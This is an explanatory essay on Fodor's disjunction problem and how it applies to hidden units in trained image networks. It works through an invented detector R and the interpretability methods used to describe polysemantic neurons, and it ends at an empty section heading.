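# What Does a Learned Detector Represent? Fodor's Disjunction Problem and Its Proposed Solutions

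## The disjunction problem and a detector to test the answers on

The disjunction problem arises in the philosophy of mind for theories that say an internal state gets its meaning from whatever causes it. For example, if dogs make a certain group of neurons fire, such a theory says the firing means that a dog is present. But foxes in poor light sometimes make the same neurons fire, so the theory has to explain why the firing means "dog" rather than "dog or fox". If it means "dog or fox", then firing in response to a fox is not a mistake. Jerry Fodor gave the problem its best-known form in *Semantics, Wisconsin Style* (1984). According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content*, no solution is generally accepted yet.

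The problem was first raised about thoughts, but it applies to any detector, meaning any internal unit or pattern whose activity people take as a signal that something is present. A detector may be a neuron in an animal's brain or a unit in an artificial network that sorts photographs. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the problem to machine learning, where researchers freely say that a network "represents" things. They point out that an internal state may vary with many objects, intermediate causes and sources of error at once, and that correlation alone does not determine which of these it represents.

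### Vehicle, content and the possibility of error

Every representation has a vehicle and a content. The vehicle is the physical or computational item that does the representing, such as the firing of a neuron. The content is what the vehicle represents, and so what must be present for the firing to be correct. The two are easy to confuse. *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, written by a philosopher for people who study the insides of networks, notes that they use the word "feature" for both, so a curve detector inside the network is a feature and so is the curve in the picture. The disjunction problem concerns content, so someone could know exactly which neuron fires, and how strongly, and still not know whether it represents dogs.

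Content also differs from what philosophers call natural meaning, the sense in which smoke means fire and a child's spots mean measles. Natural meaning cannot be false, because smoke means fire only if there is a fire. But the sentence "Colleen has measles" means that Colleen has measles even when she is well. Thoughts can be false in the same way, and so can a detector's output, if detectors can ever make mistakes. Causal theories try to build content, which can be false, out of natural meaning.

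### Why the simple theory leaves no room for error

Philosophers turned to causes partly because the older alternative, resemblance, fails. If a thought resembles a dog, the dog also resembles the thought, yet the dog does not represent the thought. Resemblance also fails to pick out individuals. A photograph of Judy looks just as much like her identical twin Trudy, but it is a photograph of Judy because of the part she played in producing it. Causation does better on both counts, and it belongs to the natural world if anything does. This last point mattered most to Fodor, who wanted a theory of the form "this state represents that condition if and only if C", where C contains no words that already presuppose representation, such as "means" or "refers".

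In the simplest theory of this form, which Fodor later named the crude causal theory, a type of state represents whatever reliably causes states of that type. In *Covariance II*, Robert Cummins applies this theory to an apparent mistake. With a dog detector and a fox as the example, his argument runs as follows.

1. Dogs reliably make the detector fire, so its firing represents "dog".
2. At dusk a fox makes the detector fire. A fox is not a dog, so the firing seems to be false.
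3. But the detector represents whatever reliably makes it fire, and foxes at dusk do so.
4. The firing therefore represents "dog or fox at dusk".
5. A fox at dusk is present, so the firing is true.

The same reasoning applies to anything else that sets the detector off, not just foxes. It joins the list of things the detector represents, so no firing is ever false. In Cummins's phrase, misrepresentation is "always upstaged by a redescription of the alleged content".

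Cummins gives two reasons why it does not help to reply that foxes do not cause the firing *reliably*. First, the fox caused the firing once, in a certain light and at a certain distance, and a fox would cause it again in exactly those circumstances, so a detailed enough description makes the connection reliable. Second, some mistakes are systematic. If a person takes every shrew for a mouse, shrews cause that person's "mouse" state as reliably as mice do, but the person is still wrong about the shrews.

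Fodor traced the problem to the nature of causes. A picture can resemble a unicorn even though unicorns don't exist, but only something real can be a cause. If a state's truth condition (what must be the case for the state to be true) is just whatever causes the state, then the condition holds every time the state occurs, so the state can never be false. Fodor did not think this argument was decisive by itself, but he thought no causal theory of the time avoided it.

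### Stampe, Dretske and Fodor's reply

The "Wisconsin" of Fodor's title is the University of Wisconsin, where much of the work on causal theories took place. Dennis Stampe's 1977 paper, *Toward a Causal Theory of Linguistic Representation*, set the terms for that work. Stampe already saw that a causal theory must distinguish the causes that fix a content from accidental ones, since a blow to the head might cause a thought of a dog without the thought being about the blow. He answered partly by appealing to normal conditions. In normal weather a tree adds one ring a year, so twelve rings represent twelve years of growth. If a drought suppresses a ring, the stump misrepresents the tree's age.

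Fred Dretske, in his 1981 book *Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, started from a lawful statistical connection instead of a bare causal one. Dretske (1983), in *Précis of Knowledge and the Flow of Information*, restated the central definition. A signal *r* carries the information that *s* is *F* if and only if

P(*s* is *F* | *r*, *k*) = 1, while P(*s* is *F* | *k*) < 1,

where *k* is whatever the receiver already knows about the source. A fuel gauge carries the information that some fuel is left only if, given the reading, the probability of there being some is 1. It follows that there is no false information, and Dretske accepted this: false information, he wrote, is no more a variety of information than a decoy duck is a kind of duck.

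But beliefs can be false, so Dretske had to explain how information gives rise to belief, and he turned to learning. While a person learns the concept "dog", a teacher makes sure the signals are good, and the learner develops an internal state that carries the information that a dog is present. After the lessons, a poorer signal can set off the same state when there is no dog, and the state then has the same content as before, but the content is false.

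Fodor called this ingenious but hopeless. No moment separates learning a concept from using it in earnest, and an innate state, which has no learning period, could never be false. His main objection is that a lawful connection covers the cases that happen not to arise as well as those that do. If a learner meets only dogs in training and later mistakes a fox for one, that fox would also have set off the state had it turned up during training. So the training connected the state with "dog or fox" all along, and the later response to the fox is true.

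Fodor then suggested a reply Dretske could make, but rejected it on behalf of both of them. The teacher would have corrected the learner if a fox had set off the state during training, but not if a dog had. This distinguishes foxes from dogs, but it makes the content depend on the teacher's intentions, whereas Dretske's theory relied on the learner's own connections with the world. Intentions also have content, so the theory would be explaining content in terms of content. This second objection is weaker against an artificial network, because its correction is a calculation that runs whether or not anybody has an intention at the time. It still has some force, because people chose the labels the calculation starts from.

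Stampe's appeal to normal conditions was not much better. Fodor argued that people are sure a faulty thermometer gives wrong readings because a thermometer is for measuring temperature. By contrast, the diameter of a coin in his pocket varies with both the air temperature and his body heat, and there is no ground for saying that it represents one while the other merely interferes. Also, even if a firing means "dog" in good light, it does not follow that a firing of the same neurons means "dog" at dusk.

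Fodor concluded in 1984 that only a natural function, what a mechanism is *for* apart from anyone's intentions, could close this gap. He accepted that states arising in normal circumstances must then be true, and admitted that causal theories have "some pretty kinky consequences". Three years later, in *Psychosemantics*, he proposed a different solution, which relies on how some causal connections depend on others.

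### Four kinds of unwanted cause

Foxes at dusk are one kind of cause that a theory has to exclude from a state's content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes four kinds, using the example of a state that supposedly means "dog". The first is look-alikes, such as foxes at odd angles, wolves, stuffed dogs and papier mâché dogs, which set the state off because they are easy to confuse with dogs. The second is interference, such as a dose of LSD, a brain tumour or well-placed microelectrodes, which could produce the state directly with no animal in view. The third is associated thoughts. The question "What kind of animal is named 'Fido'?" may make a person think of a dog, and the resulting thought is about dogs, not about the question. The fourth is the intermediate links between the dog and the state. Every dog that a person sees first casts an image on the retina, and that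 image also causes the state. The distality problem is to explain why the state represents the dog and not the image.

Not all of these causes involve a mistake. Someone who thinks of a dog on hearing the question about Fido believes nothing false, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* observe, and a person whose retina carries the image of a real dog is right that a dog is there. The disjunction problem is therefore somewhat wider than the problem of false belief, and a remedy for one kind of cause may not work for another. A requirement of normal conditions rules out electrodes and perhaps bad light, but it doesn't rule out retinal images, which form even in the best light, or questions, which people normally answer.

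### A trained network and its labels

A trained image classifier takes in a photograph as a grid of numbers and outputs a score for each label on a fixed list, such as "dog" or "car". It computes the scores from the pixels through layers of simple units. Each unit outputs a number called its activation. To compute it, the unit multiplies the activations of units in the previous layer by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results, and passes the sum through a simple function, often one that turns negative sums into zero. Units between the input and the output are called hidden units.

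The weights usually start out random, and training by error correction adjusts them. The program scores a photograph, compares the scores with the correct label, and calculates which direction to shift each weight to reduce the error. It then shifts the weights slightly and repeats the process with more photographs, often millions. Nobody assigns the hidden units their tasks, but as Landau and Keren describe, the early layers of such a network may come to function as edge detectors, while later layers become sensitive to the parts of objects.

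Dretske explained why any recogniser has to lose information. A program that recognises the letter A must discard the size, colour and orientation of each particular A to arrive at one type of internal state for all of them. In the same way, a dog detector may discard whatever distinguishes foxes from dogs, so that a fox produces the same internal state as a dog.

The word "dog" beside one of the outputs has derived content, which people confer by convention, just as they have agreed that "%" means percent. Causal theories try to explain underived content, which a state has without any such agreement, so the word does not settle what the detector represents. If a programmer swapped the words "dog" and "car" in the finished program, every hidden unit would fire exactly as before. The labels used in training did shape the weights, but they can influence what a hidden unit represents only through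 that history, not through what the words mean to a reader.

Researchers choose the names for hidden units, and a name can mislead. Cash's philosophy thesis, *The Problem of Misrepresentation Meets Connectionist Representations*, discusses a learner whose "kangaroo" state also responds to wallabies. The name makes it seem that the state must represent only kangaroos. Cash suggests that if philosophers had called it "representation #7934", they would have had to explain its content before complaining that a wallaby does not fit. The detector below therefore has only a letter for a name.

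### The detector R

R is an invented hidden unit in an image classifier. Its responses are mixed, as a real unit's can be. Chris Olah and colleagues, in a 2020 paper quoted in *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, describe a real unit that responds to cats' faces, furry legs and the fronts of cars. R "fires" when its activation passes a fixed threshold. The table gives the mix of photographs that the network receives and how often each kind makes R fire.

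| Input | Share of all inputs | How often R fires on it | Firings, as a share of all inputs | Share of R's firings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs | 10% | 90% | 9.0% | about 67% |
| Foxes | 2% | 30% | 0.6% | about 4.5% |
| Car fronts | 5% | 60% | 3.0% | about 22% |
| Everything else | 83% | 1% | 0.83% | about 6% |

The fourth column is the product of the second and third. Its entries add up to 13.43%, so R fires on about one photograph in seven. Dogs account for 9.0 of those 13.43 percentage points, or about 67% of the times R fires.

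Two of the network's outputs use R. The "dog" output combines R with a unit that responds to fur, and the "car" output combines R with a unit that responds to wheels. When a car front makes R fire and the wheel unit also fires, the network correctly answers "car". When a fox makes R fire and the fur unit also fires, the network tends to answer "dog". The error-correction procedure penalised that answer during training but never completely removed R's response to foxes.

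Three of the four kinds of unwanted cause have counterparts here. The fox is a look-alike. An engineer who sets R's activation by hand does what the electrodes do in a brain. The pattern of pixels comes between the dog and the detector, as the retinal image did. The associated thought has no obvious parallel, since a plain classifier receives only pictures. The car front is harder to fit into these kinds, because it does not look like a dog and nothing has gone wrong when the network uses R to recognise it.

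On the simple causal theory, R means "dog, fox, car front, or any of the other things that make it fire", and all of its firings are true. A flat ban on disjunctive contents would make error possible again, but it would count the wrong firings as errors. If R may mean only "dog", a third of its firings are false, and about two thirds of those are on car fronts, where they help the network reach the right answer. The ban also might not exclude foxes. Cash argues that a content which looks like a list often has a single description. For example, a learner who has seen kangaroos contrasted only with walruses may have a state that means "beast that gets about by hopping", which covers wallabies, rabbits and frogs without any "or". Similarly, "dog or fox" might be replaced by "dog-like animal", but no such everyday phrase covers both dogs and the fronts of cars. The ban could therefore exclude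 car fronts, which the network uses, while still admitting foxes, which the training penalised.

Frequency does not explain the difference either. Car fronts produce five times as many of R's firings as foxes do, but only because of the mix of photographs. If foxes made up 10% of the inputs instead of 2%, they would set R off as often as car fronts do, and calling a fox a dog would still be a mistake.

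R's response to the fox looks like an error, while the car looks like a second thing that R represents. A theory might justify revising either judgement, but it cannot simply assume them. It must explain what about R's causes, its history or its use in the rest of the network makes one of these firings false and the other true.

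## What neurons in trained image networks respond to

R is invented, but researchers have found units with equally mixed responses in real image networks. Nobody can show a unit every possible picture, so what researchers report about it depends partly on their method. They use three main methods to describe what makes a unit fire, and each can mislead.

### How researchers describe a unit's response

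The simplest way to find out what a unit responds to is to run many photographs through the network, rank them by how strongly they activate the unit, and look at the top few. But if these all show dogs on grass, we can't tell whether the dogs or the grass raised the activation. The top few are also a less reliable guide to weaker responses. Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, used a program to guess which of two images activates a unit more strongly by comparing both with the unit's top-ranked images. The program's guesses were less accurate when the two images came from further down the ranking.

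Another method is to make a new image that activates the unit as strongly as possible. A program starts from random noise, calculates how a change in the colour of each pixel would change the activation, adjusts the pixels to raise it, and repeats. As Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2016), in *Multifaceted Feature Visualization*, formulate the task, the program looks for the image *x* that maximises

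*a*(*x*) − *p*(*x*),

where *a*(*x*) is the unit's activation and *p*(*x*) is a penalty for images that do not look like natural ones. Without the penalty, the result is usually a noisy pattern that activates the unit strongly but resembles nothing in particular. The advantage over photographs, according to Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, is that the method separates the causes of a response from things that merely accompany them.

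A single synthetic image can still mislead about what a unit responds to. For one unit in GoogLeNet, a network trained on the large photograph collection ImageNet, the program produced an image with two eyes and downward-curving edges, which suggested the top of a dog's head. The researchers then had the program generate several images at once and optimised them to differ from one another. Some of the new images had no eyes, and one had upward curves, so the unit seemed to respond mostly to the texture of fur. The photographs that activated the unit were broadly consistent with this, and one showed a spoon similar in texture and colour to dog fur. Based on the first image alone, the response to the spoon would seem to be a mistake about dogs' heads, but it is much less clearly a mistake if the unit responds to a texture.

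The remaining method uses photographs whose contents people have marked and labelled. A program measures how well the places where the unit fires overlap with the regions marked with each label. Researchers don't have to interpret strange synthetic images, but they can describe the unit only in terms of the available labels.

### A unit for cats and cars

The real cat-and-car unit mentioned earlier is number 55 in layer mixed4e of InceptionV1 (also called GoogLeNet). *Zoom In* (Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, 2020) lists its causes as cat faces, cat legs and car fronts. Three years earlier, *Feature Visualization* had described the synthetic images for the same unit as cats, foxes and cars. The difference may only reflect how people named the animal faces in those images, but it matters for the disjunction problem whether "fox" belongs on the list.

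Olah and colleagues deny that the unit responds to a subtle feature shared by cats and cars. They point to the synthetic images, which contain a cat's eyes and whiskers, furry legs and shiny car fronts. They reason that everything in such an image is there because it raised the activation. If the unit responded only to two round shapes side by side, for example, adding whiskers would have made no difference. This evidence is good but not conclusive, because the 2017 article warns that rewarding a program for variety can itself introduce unrelated details, including eyes.

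The wiring of the same network provides a separate argument. A unit in an earlier layer detects cars from wheels at the bottom of its field and windows at the top. The network spreads this car signal over several units in the next layer that seem mainly to detect dogs. It separated cars from dogs before it mixed them, so the mixture can't be due to a failure to tell them apart. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, which means storing more features than there are neurons, and suggest that it works as long as dogs and cars rarely appear together. R's response to both dogs and car fronts follows this pattern.

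### Related and unrelated causes

Many units respond to pictures that look very different but show the same kind of thing. Nguyen and colleagues call such units multifaceted. They studied a network trained on 1.3 million ImageNet photographs, starting with its output units. For the "bell pepper" output, they took the roughly 1,300 training photographs of bell peppers, recorded how each one activated a late layer of the network, and sorted the photographs into ten clusters by these activations. They then averaged 15 photographs from the middle of each cluster and started a synthetic image from that average instead of from random noise. One of the resulting images showed a single red pepper on a white background, and another showed green peppers on the plant. The images for the "movie theater" output included rows of seats indoors and the front of a building at night.

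The researchers chose the number ten, so it is not a finding about the unit. The method also could not have found unrelated kinds for an output unit, because all the photographs came from one labelled class. For each hidden unit, however, they used the 1,000 images or parts of images, out of a set of 50,000, that activated it most, and these did not have to share a label. They found multifaceted units at every level of the network, with more facets at the higher levels.

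In InceptionV1, a dog-head detector combines two pathways. Over three layers, one pathway detects left-facing heads and the other detects right-facing heads, and activity in each suppresses the other. Later units respond to heads facing either way. Their wiring contains an "or", but "dog head" covers both cases, so the wiring doesn't prove that the units represent a disjunction.

Other units respond to things that share a theme but are not all the same kind of object. *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* (Goh, Olah and colleagues, 2021) examines CLIP, a family of networks trained to match images with text from the internet. One CLIP unit responds to photographs of Spider-Man in costume, drawings of him, an image of the word "spider" and photographs of spiders. A unit for the colour yellow responds to images of the words "banana" and "lemon".

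Responding to a written word is close to having an associated thought, which has no parallel in a plain classifier. An image of the word "spider" contains no spider, just as the question about Fido contains no dog. Responding to words may help a network match pictures with captions, but it can also cause errors. When the word "iPod" appeared eight times across a picture of a meerkat, CLIP gave the label "iPod" a score of 95.5%.

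A unit's strong and weak responses can also have different causes. Goh and colleagues labelled about 650 images that activated a "Donald Trump" unit to different degrees. Of the images that activated it most strongly, more than 30 standard deviations above zero, over 90% were related to Trump. The unit responded more weakly to people who had worked with him, such as Mike Pence. Whether Pence counts as a cause of the unit's "firing" therefore depends on how high the threshold for firing is set.

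Units such as number 55, whose causes appear to have nothing in common, are polysemantic. Olah and colleagues define them as multifaceted units whose cases are unrelated. What counts as unrelated can be unclear. In the Spider-Man unit, for example, spiders and a man in a costume are connected by a name and a logo but are hardly the same kind of thing. In a sample of 50 CLIP units, *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* classified 76% as interpretable, 18% as polysemantic and 6% as not yet interpretable. Because the sample is small, the 95% confidence interval for the interpretable share is wide, from 64% to 88%.

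### Responses written as logical formulas

Mu and Andreas (2020), in *Compositional Explanations of Neurons*, describe units with formulas that can contain "or", "and" and "not". An earlier method, Network Dissection, gave each unit only the label that fitted it best. Mu and Andreas studied the 512 units in the last convolutional layer of a network trained to recognise scenes. Each unit in that layer has a separate activation for each region of the picture, so a program can compare where the unit fires with where things are. The test photographs had labels for every pixel, drawn from 1,105 concepts that included scenes, objects, parts of objects and colours.

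1. Run the photographs through the network and record the unit's activation at every position.
2. Choose a threshold that the activation exceeds at only 0.5% of positions, and treat the unit as firing there.
3. Score each concept by how well it overlaps with the firing, and keep the ten best.
4. Combine these with further concepts, using "or", "and" and "not", score the longer formulas, and again keep the ten best.
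5. Repeat until the formulas reach the maximum length, which was ten concepts for most of the analysis.

The score, called intersection over union, is the number of positions where the unit fires *and* the formula is true, divided by the number where the unit fires *or* the formula is true. It equals 1 if the two match exactly and 0 if they never overlap. It is lower when the unit fires where the formula is false, or fails to fire where the formula is true.

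Network Dissection had labelled one unit "bullring", with a score of 0.05. The best formula of length ten scored 0.17. It listed bullrings, pitches, volleyball courts, baseball fields, tennis courts and similar places, but excluded football fields and railings. The phrase "sports fields other than football fields" nearly covers this list. Cash's hopping beasts illustrate the same situation, in which an apparent disjunction has a single description.

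Across all units, the average score rose 68%, from 0.059 for single labels to 0.099 for formulas of length ten. Even the longer formulas fit poorly, partly because a unit that fires at 0.5% of positions cannot score above 0.25 on a concept that covers 2% of them. Mu and Andreas suggest other reasons, including noisy activations, concepts missing from the list, and misclassifications by the units. But the score is the same whether a firing that doesn't match the formula is a misclassification or a response the formula left out, and telling which it is requires already knowing what the unit represents.

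The authors also examined a random sample of 128 units by hand. They judged that 88 of them (69%) had learned some meaningful combination of concepts, while 40 (31%) were polysemantic and fired for at least some unrelated ones. Among the 88, they found three groups:

| Group | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The words in the formula are related | 50 | Several words for towers |
| The things look alike but the words are unrelated | 28 | "cradle or autobus or fire escape" |
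| A narrower version of a listed concept | 10 | "(water or river) and not blue" |

Mu and Andreas concluded that this unit detects vertical rails, which cradles, buses and fire escapes share, though they seem as unrelated as cats and cars. The photographs had no label for vertical rails, so the formula alone could not have revealed this. The 31% figure thus depends on people's ability to spot what the items in a list have in common. They may miss a shared visual property, which would make the figure too high, or see a theme in unrelated items, which would make it too low.

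Some of the unrelated responses affected the network's answers. One unit that contributed to the answer "clean room" also responded to ice and igloos. When Mu and Andreas pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the network's answer changed from "corridor" to "clean room". Three other networks trained on the same photographs did not make this error, so it seems peculiar to the first network. By contrast, a unit that responded to water that is not blue contributed to the answer "swimming hole", and turning the water blue changed the answer to "grotto" in many of the networks. Mu and Andreas think this reflects a bias in the training photographs.

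The original search keeps only ten formulas at each step, so it can also discard the beginning of a better one. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) presents a search that is certain to find the highest-scoring formula and gives a case where the original search missed it. It warns that the original search's formulas may give a partial and misleading picture of a unit. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) scores formulas over chosen ranges of activation instead of only above one high threshold. Both methods still depend on labels. According to *CoSy* (2024), a study of how to evaluate descriptions of neurons, the original method needs photographs with marked regions and is mainly suited to convolutional units.

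### Several descriptions for one unit

Later methods can give a unit several separate descriptions instead of one formula. Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues presented one such method in *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (NeurIPS 2025). They argue that methods which assume one concept per unit create an "illusion of monosemanticity", where a unit seems to have a single meaning because the method allows only one. Their examples are neurons in language models, so the inputs are sentences rather than pictures.

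PRISM samples sentences from different levels of a neuron's activation, not just the highest, and groups the strongly activating ones into clusters. A language model then describes each cluster. Another program converts the descriptions into vectors and uses them to measure how similar the descriptions are in meaning. If the descriptions differ widely, the neuron counts as more polysemantic. PRISM also checks how well each description fits the neuron's activations.

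This replaces a person's judgement that two causes are unrelated with a measurement, which makes large surveys easier and more consistent. But the measurement compares descriptions. For the vertical-rails unit, "cradle", "bus" and "fire escape" would probably score as very different, so the unit would count as polysemantic unless one of the descriptions happened to mention rails. The number of things a unit is counted as responding to would then depend on the vocabulary of the model that wrote the descriptions.

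Mixed responses also appear in recent work on image networks that does not rely on single neurons. Sharma (2026), in *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, trained a network that recognised 70 families of aircraft with 92.2% accuracy. He then used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrites activations as a sum of a few items from a large learned dictionary. He studied eight items closely, chosen partly because they were easy to interpret, and several were still mixed. One responded only on Boeing 737s, mainly to the rear landing gear but sometimes to the area around the engine. It could be read as representing "landing gear", "landing gear or engine" or "part of a 737".

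### Similar cells in the brain

Neurons in the brain can also respond to varied stimuli. In 2005, neuroscientists reported a human neuron that responded to photographs and drawings of the actress Halle Berry, pictures of her in costume, and her written name. Goh and colleagues compare their Spider-Man unit to this neuron, which Nguyen and colleagues cite as multifaceted.

Face cells are neurons that respond more strongly to faces than to other things. A face cell can therefore also fire in response to another object, which raises the same question as R and the fox. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, recount that neuroscientists first used face cells to explain how the brain represents objects, but later turned to the information that many cells carry together. Experiments that disabled or stimulated face-selective neurons established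 that these neurons contribute to the perception of faces, but not what they compute.

Klindt and colleagues looked for mixed responses in both an image network and brains. In the network, they found combinations of units whose most activating images resembled each other more than those of individual units did. The same method gave largely similar results on three sets of recordings from the visual areas of brains, and they suggest that brains may use superposition too. This evidence is indirect, because they measured the similarity of the images with a program whose scores had matched people's judgements well only for the early layers of a network.

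### From causes to content

All these methods produce descriptions of what makes a unit fire. Mu and Andreas warn against treating their formulas as proof that a network encodes a concept, and Hu and colleagues add that information may be present in a network without playing any part in its behaviour. But even a complete and accurate list of causes would not solve the disjunction problem, as Mu and Andreas's own score shows when applied to R. With each photograph treated as a single position, the figures given earlier for R produce these scores:

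| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
| dog | 0.62 |
| dog or fox | 0.61 |
| dog or car front | 0.73 |
| dog or fox or car front | 0.71 |

The best formula is "dog or car front", which agrees with the intuition that R's response to the fox is an error and its response to the car is not. However, the formula excludes foxes only because R fires on 30% of them. If R fired on more than about 42% of foxes, and nothing else changed, the best formula would include them. If the best formula gave R's content, R's responses to foxes would then stop being errors simply because R fired on more of them.

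## Content as the best-correlated cause

Mu and Andreas's score measures how closely a unit's firing matches a description. Some theorists use this kind of match to define content. On their view, a detector represents the cause that correlates best with its firing, and a firing is false when something else causes it. Foxes can then set off a dog detector without being part of what it represents, as long as dogs correlate with the firing better than foxes do.

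### The case for using statistics alone

Correlation depends on how a detector responds now, not on how it came to respond that way. The psychologist Marius Usher thinks this is an advantage. *Comment on Ryder's SINBAD Neurosemantics* (Usher 2004) describes an experiment in which some cells in monkeys' brains first responded to cats and then, after the monkeys learned a different task, to animals with long legs. A theory that ties content to history probably implies that the cells still represent cats. Its defenders could say that only the latest training counts, but Usher replies that they would then be letting the cells' present responses determine the content.

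He also considers the "swampman", an imaginary creature that forms by accident in a swamp with a brain exactly like a person's. If content requires an evolutionary past, the swampman has no beliefs, which Usher finds hard to accept. A statistical theory avoids this result. On such a theory, if an untrained network happened to have the same weights as R's network, its copy of R would have the same content as R.

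The other main advantage is that researchers can measure correlations. Eliasmith (2005), in *Neurosemantics and Categories*, argues that they can therefore discover contents instead of stipulating them. If they suspect that some neurons represent dogs, they can record how often the neurons fire when dogs are present and when other things are, and check whether the firing depends more strongly on something else. He expects some of the answers to be surprising.

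According to Artiga and Sebastián, in *Informational Theories of Content and Mental Representation*, many neuroscientists already reason in roughly this way. These neuroscientists follow David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel, who studied the visual cortex of cats in the 1950s, and take a cell to represent whatever stimulus is most likely to produce a strong response. Researchers who name a unit in an image network after the photographs that activate it most apply the same view without stating it. They make a claim about the unit's content once they call its other responses mistakes.

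### Dretske's demand for certainty

Dretske's definition of information sets the strictest standard, a probability of 1. R does not meet it for dogs, because the probability that a dog is present when R fires is only 0.67. As Roche and Sober (2019) note in *Disjunction and Distality*, Dretske also required, roughly, that the content be the most specific condition the signal makes certain. For R, that condition is the presence of any one of the things that make it fire, so none of its firings is false.

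Dretske required certainty only during the learning period, but this does not help with R. Fodor had to imagine a fox turning up before training ended, whereas R was shown foxes in training and never completely stopped responding to them. R's firing therefore correlates with dogs, foxes, car fronts and the rest even during training. Artiga and Sebastián make the same general point, that the problem of error seems to return within the learning period.

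The obvious repair is to require less than certainty. Suppes, in *Probability and information*, a commentary on Dretske's book, called the demand for a probability of 1 a mistake, though not one that was fatal to the general plan. Any lower threshold allows some false firings, but Roche and Sober ask why it should be 0.95 and not 0.949. The choice affects which contents qualify for R. At a threshold of 0.8, "dog or car front" qualifies but "dog" does not, whereas both qualify at 0.6. Dretske later added an appeal to function. Other theorists kept to statistics but compared the causes with one another instead of setting a threshold.

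### Three ways of comparing causes

Rupert (1999), in *The Best Test Theory of Extension*, compares what he calls success rates. For a kind of thing *K* and a mental term *t*,

success rate = (times that *K*s have caused *t*) ÷ (times that *K*s have caused any mental term at all).

The term applies to the natural kind with the highest success rate, which is the share of the thoughts caused by a kind that contain the term. Natural kinds are, roughly, the kinds that figure in science, such as horses or gold. Rupert points out that horses may cause only 5% of a person's "horse" thoughts, since most come from conversation or other thoughts. But when a horse causes a thought, it is almost always a "horse" thought, so the success rate of horses may be above 99%. A cow on a dark night occasionally causes a "horse" thought, but cows usually cause "cow" thoughts, so their success rate for "horse"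 is low and the "horse" thought is an error.

Usher (2001), in *A Statistical Referential Theory of Content*, uses a similar comparison without restricting it to natural kinds, and adds a comparison between detectors. A detector *D* represents a cause *S* if and only if

1. P(*D* fires | *S*) is higher than P(*D* fires | any other cause), and
2. P(*S* | *D* fires) is higher than P(*S* | any other detector fires).

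Usher derives the first condition from a measure of information, log [P(*D* fires | *S*) ÷ P(*D* fires)]. The denominator is the same for every candidate cause, so the measure ranks causes in the same order as P(*D* fires | *S*) alone. This order does not change when a cause becomes rarer. A vulnerable animal's "danger" state can produce far more false alarms than true ones and still represent danger, because danger sets it off more reliably than anything else does.

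Eliasmith starts from the joint distribution, which gives the probability of every combination of cause and response. He proposes that a group of neurons refers to the causes that its activity depends on most strongly across all stimulus conditions, such as every distance and level of lighting. He measures this dependence by mutual information, the average amount that knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. He also requires a causal connection, since two things can be correlated by coincidence, as when a clock strikes twelve in one city and someone in another goes to lunch.

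On Eliasmith's account, a "dog" state is in error when it depends most on a cat on one occasion, although it depends most on dogs over all conditions. He considers the objection that the state depends even more on "dogs or this cat", and answers that, over all conditions, this cat is more closely connected with the person's "cat" state. This answer works only if the person has a "cat" state, so it cannot exclude foxes if R's network has no unit that responds better to foxes than R does.

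### The measures applied to R

R's content depends on which of these measures a theory uses. In the table, the *hit rate* is the probability that R fires given the cause, and the *share of firings* is the probability of the cause given that R fires. Mutual information is the average reduction in uncertainty about whether R fires from learning whether the cause is present. With *x* standing for the cause's presence or absence and *r* for R's firing or silence, it is

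the sum, over the four combinations, of P(*x*, *r*) × log₂ [P(*x*, *r*) ÷ (P(*x*) × P(*r*))].

| Candidate content | Hit rate | Share of firings | Mutual information, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | **0.90** | 0.67 | 0.267 |
| dog or fox | 0.80 | 0.71 | 0.255 |
| dog or car front | 0.80 | 0.89 | 0.356 |
| dog or fox or car front | 0.74 | **0.94** | **0.362** |

By hit rate, R represents "dog", and its responses to foxes and car fronts are both errors. Adding another cause cannot raise the hit rate above that of "dog", because a combination's hit rate is the average of its members' hit rates, weighted by how common they are. R fires on 90% of dogs and 30% of foxes, and dogs are five times as common, so the hit rate for "dog or fox" is 80%. The hit rate for "dog or car front" is also 80%, because car fronts have a higher hit rate than foxes but also make up more of the photographs.

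The hit rate also favours descriptions that are too narrow. Suppose R fires on 98% of dogs photographed from the front and on fewer of those photographed from behind. "Dog seen from the front" then has a higher hit rate than "dog", so R would count as wrong when it fires at a dog's back. Unless R responds equally often to every sort of dog, some narrower description will have a higher hit rate than "dog". Rupert's restriction to natural kinds would exclude "dog seen from the front", but Usher's conditions have no such restriction.

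The share of firings has the opposite fault of always favoring the longest list of causes, because each added cause accounts for a few more firings. "Any photograph" would score 1.00, and if that were R's content, R could never be wrong.

Mutual information depends on how often R fires when the cause is present and how often it fires when the cause is absent. Adding car fronts to "dog" raises the score a lot, because R fires on most of them. The effect of adding foxes depends on whether car fronts are already on the list. When the list contains only dogs, R fires on 90% of them and about 5% of everything else. Its 30% rate for foxes fits better with everything else, so adding foxes lowers the score. Once car fronts are on the list, R fires on 80% of the things on it and just under 2% of everything else. The rate for foxes now fits slightly better with the things on the list, so adding foxes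 raises the score.

The margin is small. If R fired on 25% of foxes instead of 30%, "dog or car front" would score highest. Mutual information therefore has the same weakness as Mu and Andreas's score, and R is even closer to the point where the highest-scoring candidate changes.

Usher's measure of information ranks "dog" first, at 2.74 bits, and the combination of all three last, at 2.46. Roche and Sober point out that philosophers sometimes call this quantity "mutual information", although in information theory the term means the average in the table. Two theories could therefore both define content as the cause with the highest mutual information but assign different contents to R.

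Methods for describing units also resemble different measures. A unit's top-activating photographs sample its strongest firings, so they resemble the share of firings and depend on which photographs the researchers collected. A synthetic image is closer to the hit rate, because the program that makes it searches for the most effective cause, however rare that cause may be in photographs.

### Rival detectors and mimics

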